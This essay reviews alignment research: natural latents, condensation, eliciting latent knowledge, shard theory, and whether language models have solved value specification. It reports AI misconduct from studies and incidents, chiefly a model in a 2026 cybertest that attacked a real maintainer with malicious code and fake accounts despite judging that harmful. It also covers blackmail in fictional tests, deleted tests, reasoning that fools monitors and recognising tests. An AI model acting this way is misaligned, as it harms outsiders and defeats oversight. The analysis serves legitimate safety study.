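A participant in the discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out that, if the theorem were robust, a superintelligence only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world would need to have concepts there that translate approximately into ours. The authors replied that the theorem isn't always robust in this way, although a version based on weighing all possible computer programs, as AIXI does, avoids the problem. Another participant noted that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine, such as, perhaps, whether a friend is sincere. Such concepts fail the theorem's redundancy condition, so it guarantees nothing about them.

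The theorem also shows only that a translation exists. Designers still have to work out which of a neural network's internal variables to use and how to combine them. A co-author warned in the same discussion that anyone applying the results directly to large language models was probably "very deeply confused". The plan was to complete a theory of agency before applying it. Even once somebody has found the concept, the mathematics doesn't give an AI a reason to pursue it.

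The proof of one of the theory's supporting results was found to be flawed in 2025. The result concerns an earlier, looser definition of natural latents, which required only that once you had seen one part, you would learn nothing more about the latent from the other. Neither part had to reveal the latent completely. For example, a foggy bathroom mirror and goose pimples could both depend on the temperature without revealing it exactly. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) reported that whenever a latent meets the looser conditions approximately, another one meets the strict conditions with at most nine times the error. That October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that a step in the proof was false. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*,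 repaired the step for a different measure of error, but this did not restore the theorem.

In August 2026 Lorell proved the result after all, with the help of AI models and a computer check in the proof language Lean, but with a factor of 1,771 instead of nine. Others, also using AI, soon reduced the factor to 96, and numerical experiments suggest that the true value is about 2. A smaller factor makes the result more useful in practice. If the loose conditions hold with a total error of 0.001 bits, a factor of 1,771 allows an error of almost 1.8 bits in the strict ones, while a factor of 96 allows less than 0.1. The translation theorem did not depend on this result, because it starts from a latent that meets the strict conditions. The repaired result makes it easier to show that such latents exist, because the loose conditions are easier to test on data.

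### Sorting knowledge into notebooks

A single natural latent captures what several things have in common, but an AI's model contains concepts at many levels. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of concepts. *Elementary Condensation* (2026) describes the theory's central claim as roughly that there is a right answer to which concepts some data contains, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on it.

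Abram Demski's introduction, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, the clerk has to fetch every notebook labelled with any of them, and the aim is to keep that pile small.

Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another about population dynamics. Each needs ten pages of its own and the same five pages on differential equations.

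| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one question | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 25 | 25 |
| One notebook per question, with the shared pages copied into each | 15 | 30 |
| Shared pages in a notebook of their own | 15 | 25 |

The last arrangement is at least as good as the others for every visitor, and it is the one that picks out differential equations as a concept. For ordinary data compression, the single notebook would be good enough, because only the total length matters. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latents and the answers are the variables they explain. For many tosses of one biased coin, the notebook that the clerk always needs contains the coin's bias.

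Eisenstat proved that two systems of latents that both organise the same variables nearly perfectly must approximately correspond. Later work showed that one can turn a natural latent into a condensation, and that the agreement theorem for exact natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. In practice, though, condensation is harder to achieve than compression. According to *Condensation*, some data cannot be organised nearly perfectly. The theory also ignores how much computation is needed, and its rule that a clerk must fetch every relevant notebook is hard to justify except by the good theorems it leads to.

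In *Research Directions in Condensation* (2026), Eisenstat asked when the agreement theorem has useful consequences. The theorem works well if each latent can be recovered from any of many different small samples of the observations, and if the latents affect clearly different sets of observations. His example is a collection of biased dice, where each observation is the sum of two rolls. No single observation reveals a die's bias, but a large enough sample does.

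In scenes from ordinary life, the information in different latents is harder to separate. One latent might describe the overall shape of a tree and another the shape of a branch, and inferring the tree's shape may require looking near the branch. In such cases, Eisenstat expects each latent in one system to correspond to a few in the other, rather than exactly one. That would be enough for de Blanc's purpose, since translating a goal from one system to the other only requires a way to calculate the old concept from the new ones.

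Both theories address a restricted version of the ontology problem. They still require a concept to survive a change of model, but they assume that the two models are about the same observations and, for natural latents, that they make the same predictions. A scientific revolution that left the old predictions about diamonds intact would satisfy these assumptions, but one that revealed unexpected kinds of diamond might not.

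### Asking the AI what it knows

The Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, tried to find concepts in an AI's model without assuming they would be natural. Its 2021 report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people choose the sequence whose video looks best. A burglar might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would then look fine, even though the AI's model might well represent the theft.

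The obvious remedy is to train a second program, the reporter, to read the AI's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People can supply the correct answers in cases they understand. A reporter that translates what the AI knows into human terms would do well in this training, but so would one that predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever people can judge the situation correctly, so they give different answers only when people are relying on the reporter for something they can't see.

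Training may even favour the reporter that imitates people. If burglars fooled the human labellers in 1% of the training cases, an honest translator's correct answers in those cases would be marked wrong, while the imitator would match every label.

Christiano and his colleagues tested each training method against the worst plausible case they could describe, even if it was unlikely, and no method in the report worked in every such case. For example, a developer might reward the reporter for being simple, hoping that translating the AI's model is simpler than imitating a person. But the AI's model could be so unlike ours that translating it is more complicated. Rewarding speed fails similarly, because translating such a model might take longer than predicting a human's answer.

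Wentworth looks for conditions under which different minds will share concepts and hopes that the world satisfies them, whereas Christiano wanted a method that would work even if it doesn't. Christiano's worst-case problem is therefore closer to MIRI's original demand, although it requires people to understand less. A researcher on the project explained in 2022 that people would not have to understand most of what the AI was thinking. They would need answers only to a limited set of questions, enough to judge how good an action's consequences would be. He also warned against using a reporter to ask an AI whether it was deceiving people, because the AI might not know.

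The same researcher told Soares that the work was not meant to address a sharp left turn. He saw it as one part of specifying what to reward, whereas he took Soares's worry to be mainly about which goals an AI acquires from training. A perfect reporter would find diamond in the AI's model. It might also keep track of diamond, if developers could retrain the reporter whenever the model changed. They could then reject any plan that the reporter predicted would lose the diamond. They would not need to make the AI pursue diamond, provided that it had no goals of its own that led it to undermine the arrangement.

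### From answers to explanations

Later work at the Alignment Research Center tried to avoid training a reporter on human answers. It built on *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), which studied how to make estimates from incomplete arguments. Such estimates treat two quantities as unrelated until an argument shows how they are connected. If two events each happen half the time, the first estimate is that they happen together a quarter of the time. Noticing, say, a common cause would then change the estimate.

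In the vault example, the idea is to explain the AI's predictions and then check whether the explanation changes. Suppose three cameras have always agreed that the diamond was there. Such consistent agreement would be very unlikely if the cameras were unrelated, and the explanation is that there was a diamond in front of them. Now the AI considers a plan after which all three cameras will still show a diamond, but because somebody has hacked them. The old explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, so the system raises an alarm. The system only has to detect that the cameras agree for a new reason, so nobody has to find the part of the model that represents the diamond.

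This replaces the problem of translating the AI's concepts with the problem of recognising a different explanation. It needs a reliable method for explaining a neural network's behaviour, and in 2022 Christiano's team was still writing candidate algorithms and looking for cases where they failed. It also needs a way to tell dangerous changes from harmless ones. A new lamp in the vault would change why the cameras show what they do without putting the diamond at risk. If the designers allow too many such changes, they may also allow the hacking. The approach also would not carry a goal from one model to another, because an alarm indicates that something has changed but not what the goal should now refer to.

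### Training an AI to want diamond

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner proposed the more direct approach of training an AI until it wanted diamond, relying on the concept of diamond it had formed for itself. He did not try to define diamond or locate it in the AI's model.

In his plan, the AI would first learn about the world from recorded data, so that it had a concept of diamond before anyone rewarded it. Trainers would then reward it for reaching diamonds in many different situations. If the AI's concept of diamond led it to the reward, training would strengthen the connection between that concept and its decisions. Turner called such a learned influence on decisions a "shard". The reward would not need to define diamond perfectly, because the AI would come to want diamonds rather than the reward itself. As it grew more capable and began to reflect on its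 own values, it would foresee that losing its interest in diamonds would lead to fewer diamonds, so it would protect that interest.

Turner openly weakened MIRI's problem. His AI only has to make a lot of diamond, not as much as possible, and it may have other goals. This change is reasonable for testing whether developers can give an AI a goal about something in the world, because an AI that filled a galaxy with diamond and did other things elsewhere would show that they can.

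Soares replied in the same month with *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem*. He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce a robot that moves towards diamonds but isn't generally intelligent. To make it intelligent, developers would have to put it in situations that require hard thinking, and the rewards there would also reinforce goals that have little to do with diamond, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even the goals related to diamond might be about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near a diamond. The AI would have to resolve conflicts between these goals when it began to reflect, and Soares expected the result to depend heavily on accidents of training.

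Turner's plan offers an answer to all three tasks. The AI finds the concept by learning it, pursues it because of the rewards, and keeps track of it for the same reason that it protects its other values. But the last step works only if the AI already knows what would count as keeping track. Lab-grown diamonds show why this is doubtful. Some buyers accepted them as diamonds, while others wanted only stones from the ground, even though both groups had learned the word from much the same examples and neither was wrong about the physics. An AI trained on gemstones would likewise have to decide whether thin industrial films or simulated crystals count as diamonds, and its answer might differ from MIRI's.

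It is less clear what the plan's failure would show. Soares expected diamond to be an easier target than human welfare, but a reader of his 2022 critique objected that it may not be. A method might work by learning what people value, and help with simple goals only indirectly, through those learned values. Failing to build a diamond maximiser would then not show that nobody could build an AI that cares about people.

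Neither essay reports an experiment, so the disagreement rests on different expectations about training. Turner shows that a trained preference could in principle answer MIRI's question. Whether it would do so depends on what the AI learns to want. We cannot determine that from its behaviour in training alone, because a preference for diamond and a preference for glittering stones can lead to the same actions there.

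### Do language models already care about the world?

The same question came up again in 2026, this time about existing language models. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Yudkowsky listed 43 reasons to expect that building AGI would end in disaster. Point 19 was that nobody knew how to use training to direct an AI's thinking at particular things in its environment, rather than at fairly shallow functions of its inputs and rewards. For example, an AI that cared only about its inputs might prefer a convincing picture of a diamond to a real one.

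Four years later, a reviewer of the whole list found this point irritating but hard to answer. It reminded the reviewer of people who insist that language models are "just" predicting the next word. The reviewer suggested that someone could watch an AI build a giant structure around the sun and still ask whether it was only trying to improve its sensory data. Several readers replied that Yudkowsky was not claiming that an AI could never have goals about the world, only that developers did not know how to give it the ones they chose. The reviewer agreed to remove the passage because it had attacked a weaker argument than Yudkowsky's.

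One critic of the review argued that a model's stated preference in conversation cannot show whether the model wants something to be true or only to appear true. Models also often make their work look successful when it isn't, which suggests that training has taught them to care about appearances. The critic knew of no public technique that gives good reason to expect otherwise.

A defender of current methods replied that this habit has become less common in at least one respect. Earlier models sometimes deleted all of a program's tests to get a report with no failures, and newer ones do so less often. If developers can reduce such behaviour, they can influence whether a model cares about working software or only about a clean report. They may only have replaced one preference about appearances with another, but the defender saw no reason to think that training systematically favours such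 preferences.

The vault provides such a reason. When the people or programs that grade a model can be fooled, training rewards the appearance of success rather than success itself, just as it rewarded the reporter that imitated people. The decline in deleted tests could mean that models have come to want working software, or that they have learned to avoid tricks that graders now catch. Distinguishing these explanations would require tasks in which the model can tell that a fault exists and has good reason to believe that no grader will find it. If the model gave something up to fix the fault anyway, that would be evidence of a preference about the software.

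The defender also argued that Wentworth's project, which began in 2021, showed that point 19 was already false when Yudkowsky wrote it. This overstates what the project shows. Natural latents are about whether a concept in one model has a counterpart in another. They might help developers locate the concept of working software inside an AI, but they do not provide a training method that makes the AI act on that concept.

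By the end, the two sides nearly agreed. The critic claimed that nobody knows what present models prefer or has a reliable way to choose those preferences. The critic did not claim that models care only about their inputs, and expected a future superintelligence to care about things in the world. The defender found this reasonable, but said that Yudkowsky had made those points elsewhere in his list, and that point 19 was supposed to identify a further obstacle that applied to facts rather than appearances.

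On that narrower question, the defender has the better case. Nothing in the exchange shows that a goal about the world is impossible to learn, and an AI that predicts its inputs well has to represent much of what causes them. But an AI that cares about the world could still care about the wrong part of it, or about something that stops matching diamond once its model of the world improves. MIRI asked for a goal that developers had chosen and that would keep its meaning. Showing that language models have some preferences about the world would remove one objection to training as a solution, but developers would still have to meet both requirements.

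## Have language models solved value specification?

Before developers can give an AI a good goal, they have to specify one. MIRI expected this to be hard because human values are complex, a difficulty Yudkowsky illustrated years before language models existed in his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the essay, someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a wish-granting machine hurls her out of it. The wisher also wanted her to survive, unburned, and had many other conditions that nobody would think to mention. Yudkowsky thought the list of conditions was finite, since a human brain contains all the judgements its owner would make, but he did not think it was short or that it reduced to something simple such as happiness.

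Leaving out even one human value could spoil the result. A future designed without regard for boredom, for instance, might consist of people replaying the same excellent experience forever. The complexity of value is one of five theses from which Yudkowsky concluded that making a friendly AI is much harder than making any AI at all, though the extra difficulty is limited.

Soares took the cauldron example in his 2017 talk at Google from Disney's *Fantasia*, where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. The broom's objective rewards a full cauldron and leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Each extra bucket makes it very slightly more certain that the cauldron is full, and the objective has no penalty for flooding the room.

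### Knowing, scoring and acting

Arguments about whether language models have solved this problem often run together three abilities:

- **Understanding.** The AI could say what people value, for example that Mickey would hate a flooded workshop.
- **A usable value function.** People can describe any outcome and get back a score that reflects what they value. MIRI's researchers called the search for such a function value identification or value specification.
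- **Acting on it.** The AI's own decisions follow that score.

An AI that understands human values might lie about them or say nothing, and then people can't use its knowledge to score anything. Even a perfect value function has no effect on an AI that pursues something else.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4 had made one part of the problem look easier than MIRI had said. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

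1. MIRI expected it to be hard to obtain a function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does.
2. MIRI counted this as a difficulty in its own right, in addition to getting an AI to pursue what the function approves.
3. GPT-4 answers ordinary moral questions sensibly, usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say, and gives its judgement to anyone who asks. It, or a model soon to follow, can therefore serve as an adequate value function.
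4. So this part of the problem is easier than MIRI thought, and MIRI should regard alignment as somewhat easier overall.

Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that value specification was completely solved. He agreed that MIRI had never expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

Barnett suspected that MIRI had been pessimistic because it expected AI to understand language only just before AGI, too late to help with alignment. Rob Bensinger of MIRI confirmed that he and Yudkowsky had not expected GPT-4's command of language so early. As further evidence, Barnett cited a 2010 exchange in which Yudkowsky praised the remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". But a reader who checked the context found that the remark was about how soon AI would be able to control Earth's destiny after it could understand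 English. The exchange is therefore evidence of what Yudkowsky forecast, but it doesn't show which part of alignment he considered hard.

### Was understanding ever the hard part?

MIRI's researchers rejected the argument. Soares said he had long thought that most of the problem lay in "pointing powerful cognition at anything at all", rather than in choosing what to point it at. He recalled that everyone in the older discussions assumed an AI could work out what people meant by "value" by reading Wikipedia and observing some people, and that the hard part was making it care. Years earlier, Bensinger had written an essay about a genie that knows what people mean but doesn't care. Yudkowsky added a note to his essay on wishes. According to readers who later reviewed the dispute, the note said that the essay was about how much information human values contain and was not a parable about AI.

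Barnett based his answer on older texts. In Bensinger's essay, programmers write an AI's utility function before they fully understand human values. The AI later understands those values better than they did, but it keeps pursuing the original function regardless of what they intended, so a mistake in that function is fatal. In his 2017 talk, Soares said that the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and ensuring that the system really maximises the objective this process produces. He had also written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

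These texts support Barnett's second premise, that MIRI treated finding the function as a separate and difficult task. The texts are also compatible with Soares's recollection that it was the smaller of the two tasks, since none of them compares how difficult the two are.

The first premise is harder to settle, because the texts are less clear about how good the function had to be. A page on Arbital, a reference site that collected MIRI's ideas, describes a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns "our true intended notion of value V in all its glory". The page reports that by 2017 every formal proposal for learning such a function had quickly failed. GPT-4 has the more modest task of judging a description in words, whose writer has already decided which facts to include.

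Barnett thought it unreasonable to demand better judgement than a human's. The essay on wishes referred to the judgements "you would make", and Yudkowsky had said in his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism that he was not asking for perfect goals, only for an AI that would not kill everyone. But even that modest aim may require a very reliable function if the AI uses the function to choose among plans nobody has thought of before. Barnett described value specification as the search for a utility function "that can be optimized safely". His evidence about GPT-4 did not test that, because it concerned ordinary requests and ordinary moral questions.

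### A score that is right 99% of the time

Suppose a function marks plans out of 10. It marks 99 plans in every 100 correctly, and none of these deserves more than 9. The remaining plan is a disaster, but the function gives it a 10. An AI draws some number of plans at random and carries out the one with the highest mark.

| Plans the AI considers | Chance that it carries out a disaster |
|---|---|
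| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | about 10% |
| 100 | about 63% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.99% |

The function is equally accurate in every row. Searching harder makes the outcome worse because the search selects options with high scores, and the highest scores are the function's mistakes.

MIRI called this kind of failure edge instantiation and discussed it alongside the complexity of value. The option that scores best tends to be an extreme one that the designers never considered. Barnett acknowledged edge instantiation as another difficulty MIRI had foreseen. GPT-4's good answers are strong evidence about how hard it is to capture complex values, but they provide little evidence about edge instantiation, because people mostly ask GPT-4 about cases that others have already discussed.

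The example assumes the worst kind of error. If the function gave the plans it misjudged low or middling marks, the search would pass over them. Designers could also have the AI search less hard. If 1,000 plans include ten overrated disasters, an AI that picks at random from the hundred with the best marks carries out a disaster one time in ten instead of always. But it also gives up some of the benefit of finding the best plan, and a one-in-ten chance of disaster is still far too high if a disaster means human extinction.

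In the discussion of Barnett's essay, a participant trying to explain MIRI's view argued that optimising hard for people's verbal approval would be fatal, because what people say about moral questions is only a proxy for what they value. The same would be true of their answers about corrigibility. A system only slightly more capable than people would still have this problem, because it would help build its successors, and that process also searches hard for whatever scores well. Barnett thought that having a function would make the remaining work easier, since an AI would only have to care about maximising "this function" and not about the whole of human value. This may be true, but the AI would then also search hard for outcomes that the function mistakenly rates highly.

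Training a language model to produce answers that another model rates highly is similar to searching for the highest score from a separate value function, although language models do not normally choose their actions by such a search. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in one such rating model, a preference model that Anthropic had trained to judge the conversations of Claude, its family of language models. When they used it to select good examples of an AI facing an ethical dilemma while working independently, it did worse than a language model that simply checked whether the AI had behaved well. They concluded that the preference model was poorly calibrated for such situations.

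### Teaching reasons as well as behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues mainly studied how to change what a model does. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage a competitor's research or frame a person for a crime to achieve its goal. It misbehaved 22% of the time on average. They then tried several kinds of extra training, and measured the amount of text in tokens (words or parts of words).

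| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 30 | 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 | about 1% |
| Conversations in which an AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

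The last result is the most surprising, because the training differed so much from the test. In the training conversations the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, while in the test the AI had to act, using software tools. The conversations still worked as well as twenty-eight times as much text about situations like the test. The model trained on them also did best in a broader automated audit of its behaviour, where training directly for the test had brought no improvement.

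Most of the reduction in misbehaviour came from the quality of the reasons. As the last step in preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

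These experiments are good evidence that training can turn a model's understanding of ethics into better conduct, including conduct that nobody demonstrated to it. They also show how easily a developer could be misled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored almost perfectly on the blackmail test after training on similar situations, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained on broader material. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the story was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues do not treat a score of zero as a guarantee of good conduct, because their tests cover a limited number of situations.

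Examples of good behaviour may fail to carry over to new situations because they are compatible with more than one set of values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained each of two models on documents about a different set of written principles, then gave both identical training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values. An AI that refuses to blackmail an engineer might be acting out of respect for people or following a rule about blackmail, and the refusal looks the same in both cases.

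Other results from 2026 are mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours. But Jack Lindsey, writing for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

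These findings can both be true. Chen and colleagues chose faults for which public tests already existed, so the agents always knew what they were trying to reduce. Lindsey described a developer's experience with models in general use, where developers notice some faults only when they cause trouble. MIRI's concern was closer to Lindsey's, because MIRI wanted a goal that would stay good in situations its designers had not foreseen.

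### An attack the model called harmful

Such a fault emerged in July 2026, when AISI tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately left internet access on, the usual safeguards against hacking were off, and the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, though nobody was harmed.

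Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run with simulated tools to find out whether the model had misunderstood the situation. They stopped the run just before the attack and added up to sixteen statements to the summary of earlier work that a model relies on during long tasks. Each statement suggested either that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise or that the model was on the real internet. The researchers then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

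After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all sixteen, it still attacked in every run. When Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the study often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause harm. The size of this gap depended on the question, and only three models showed it clearly when asked just whether the maintainer was real.

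Mythos 5 therefore had the understanding that MIRI took for granted. Once it had enough evidence, it also gave the correct judgement when people asked, as Barnett's argument requires. But it did not act on this judgement, and in many runs it may never have considered it. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacks included any explicit thought about harm to real people or systems.

When the models did consider whether the maintainer was real, they often reasoned badly. Järviniemi and colleagues listed fifteen kinds of clearly invalid argument, and Mythos 5 used them more than any other model. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated and the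 attack therefore acceptable. They called this a form of motivated reasoning and suspected, on indirect evidence, that training had favoured completing tasks.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a model as a value function by asking it whether each plan is good. Mythos 5 was more likely to get the answer wrong when given the unedited summary, so the check might well have approved the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in a similar incident at Anthropic, an automated monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour because the model's faulty reasoning made it look justified. The Arbital page assumed that a superintelligence would be good at working out the facts, so a function from facts to values would probably solve the whole problem. But an AI with a correct value function can still do great harm if its view of the facts shifts towards whatever lets it finish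 its task.

In a later comment on his essay, Barnett restated his main point that many people around 2015 had imagined an AI pursuing a flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models generally do what their users intend. This is a fair description of how they handle everyday requests, but the AISI incident looks more like Mickey's broom. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incident partly to a willingness to take harmful actions "in pursuit of a narrow task". The comparison is imperfect because the broom did exactly what its objective said, while Mythos 5 went outside the limits of its exercise. Better wording might not have helped, since a few runs continued even after an explicit instruction to stop.

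A larger experiment suggests that newer models do better. Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of three Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 or tested alongside it, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the more recent Anthropic models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs. Their lower rates may therefore reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it said that its tool results were fabricated.

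### Principles in ordinary language

Developers now rely on language models' understanding of values by describing a model's character and principles in ordinary sentences and training the model on them. Anthropic has said it generally preferred broad traits, such as a commitment to telling the truth, to narrow opinions. Nobody can list every situation a model will meet, and the experiments on advice and stories suggest that a model does better in new situations when it has learned why some actions are better than others.

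Ordinary language leaves some questions open. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to set different prices for regions with different incomes, where the principles of business effectiveness and fairness lead to different answers. If the document does not resolve such conflicts, the training signal is mixed and models settle them differently. Developers can add guidance for the conflicts they notice, but the model must use its own judgement for the rest.

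With this method, nobody has to write out everything people value, a task that the story about wishes made seem hopeless. The model has already learned most of it from human writing, and a short document can refer to what it has learned. A current model asked to plan a rescue from a burning building would not need to be told that the mother should survive. To this extent, Barnett is right that part of MIRI's problem turned out to be easier than expected.

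MIRI also required the goal to stay good when a very competent system pursues it. The written principles address a weaker version of this requirement. They are meant to produce acceptable behaviour in the situations a model is likely to meet, and no result shows that they would remain safe if a system searched much harder for ways to satisfy them. Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation keeps the stronger requirement, but so far it rests mostly on conjecture.

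The weaker requirement might be enough. Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) argues that an AI with quite alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Developers could then use its work to help make the next generation safe, without first obtaining a value function that would survive unlimited optimisation. Yudkowsky and Soares are more doubtful about what present models' good behaviour means. In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, they suggest that a tangle of context-dependent mechanisms drives such models. Some versions of Claude protect their own harmlessness in some situations, while others have tried to kill their operators in fictional tests.

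Carlsmith's argument can hold even if a model's values are inconsistent across contexts in this way, but it requires the model to behave well wherever a failure would be very harmful. Those cases include long tasks with little supervision in which the model has the means to do serious harm. Mythos 5 acted against its own stated judgement on such a task.

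## What do the answers imply for the claim that alignment is intrinsically hard?

MIRI worked for years on reflective stability, corrigibility, ontology identification and value specification, and then stopped. It is tempting to conclude that alignment is intrinsically hard. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. MIRI made a serious attempt at its problems.
2. The attempt failed because of the problems themselves, and not because MIRI was small, used the wrong methods or ran out of time.
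3. Any safe design for a very capable AI has to solve these problems.
4. Nobody else has solved them.

"Hard" also has more than one meaning. Some problems are hard for anyone, meaning that a large, able field would probably fail to solve them even after decades of work. Alignment is intrinsically hard only if it is hard in this sense. Other problems are hard to formulate. Nobody could prove much about computation in general until Alan Turing and others defined it in the 1930s, but a rich theory soon followed. Still other problems are hard only with particular tools. Trisecting an arbitrary angle is impossible with a compass and an unmarked ruler, but easy if the ruler has two marks on it.

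### What one group's failure can show

MIRI's attempt was serious, though small. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three of MIRI's papers, and Soares replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). One reviewer found problems in a proof, and MIRI added clarifications. Another called the researchers smart but thought they had "no real computer science sensibilities". Soares agreed that two of the papers were not very impressive on their own. One gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that respects the logical relations between them, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add up to more than 1. The other gave a method for learning from patterns, for instance that a distant digit of π is as likely to be 3 as 5. The simple versions of these methods seemed incompatible,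 and the effort to combine them led to logical induction. MIRI could therefore make progress on at least some questions that it had managed to state exactly.

Paul Christiano made the main objection to blaming MIRI's lack of progress on the problems themselves in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism. He thought Yudkowsky was confident that alignment is difficult largely because of his own experience working on it. Christiano countered that society had put very little total effort into the problem, and that MIRI would probably have made no significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He therefore called MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility "not much evidence" that corrigibility is unworkable.

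MIRI's failure is evidence that alignment is intrinsically hard only to the extent that MIRI would have succeeded at an easier problem. A toddler's failure to lift a suitcase, for example, is little evidence that the suitcase is heavy. Christiano added that showing why one version of an idea fails does not show that every version will, since later researchers can choose the details.

Christiano also conceded a point that limits his objection. Researchers in most fields choose problems partly because they look solvable, whereas people took up alignment because it was important, and nobody has made sure that it is "fair". The success rate of other fields is therefore a poor guide to the odds of solving alignment. He concluded that we mostly don't know how hard alignment is, and that it may well be very hard.

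MIRI's choice of methods makes its failure even harder to interpret. Soares told the reviewers that some deep problems might be ill-suited to the standard methods of computer science rather than especially hard, and that this gave a small group with unusual methods a chance. But a problem can also be ill-suited to MIRI's methods, and Kosoy believes this is true of everything MIRI modelled with formal proof. Soares also admitted that he chose questions using mathematical intuitions that he found very difficult to explain. He hoped that outsiders could judge these intuitions better once MIRI had a record of solving such problems, or failing to. By that standard, the record is at least as much evidence against MIRI's intuitions about what to work on as it is evidence that alignment is hard.

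MIRI's leaders do not infer that alignment is intrinsically hard. Soares denies thinking it exceptionally hard. He says that intelligence may be more complicated than physics, but that people can observe their own minds more directly than they can observe particles. He thought that humanity would probably have to master the subject before getting much practice with AGI, and that this made matters worse, but he did not think this alone was reason to give up hope. Yudkowsky is more pessimistic about the people involved. He thinks alignment is too hard for anyone now working on it, which is a weaker claim than that no one could solve it. He does not expect a clever theory to remove the need to enhance human intelligence first.

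### Must a safe AI solve these problems?

The best argument that developers can't avoid this kind of theory comes from Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. It concerns any aspect of agency that we don't understand, such as how an agent reasons about itself. An AI without that aspect is probably too weak to protect humanity from other, unaligned AI systems, while an AI with it is probably unaligned itself, because few possible AIs are aligned and a phenomenon the designers can't explain is likely to lead them to build one that isn't.

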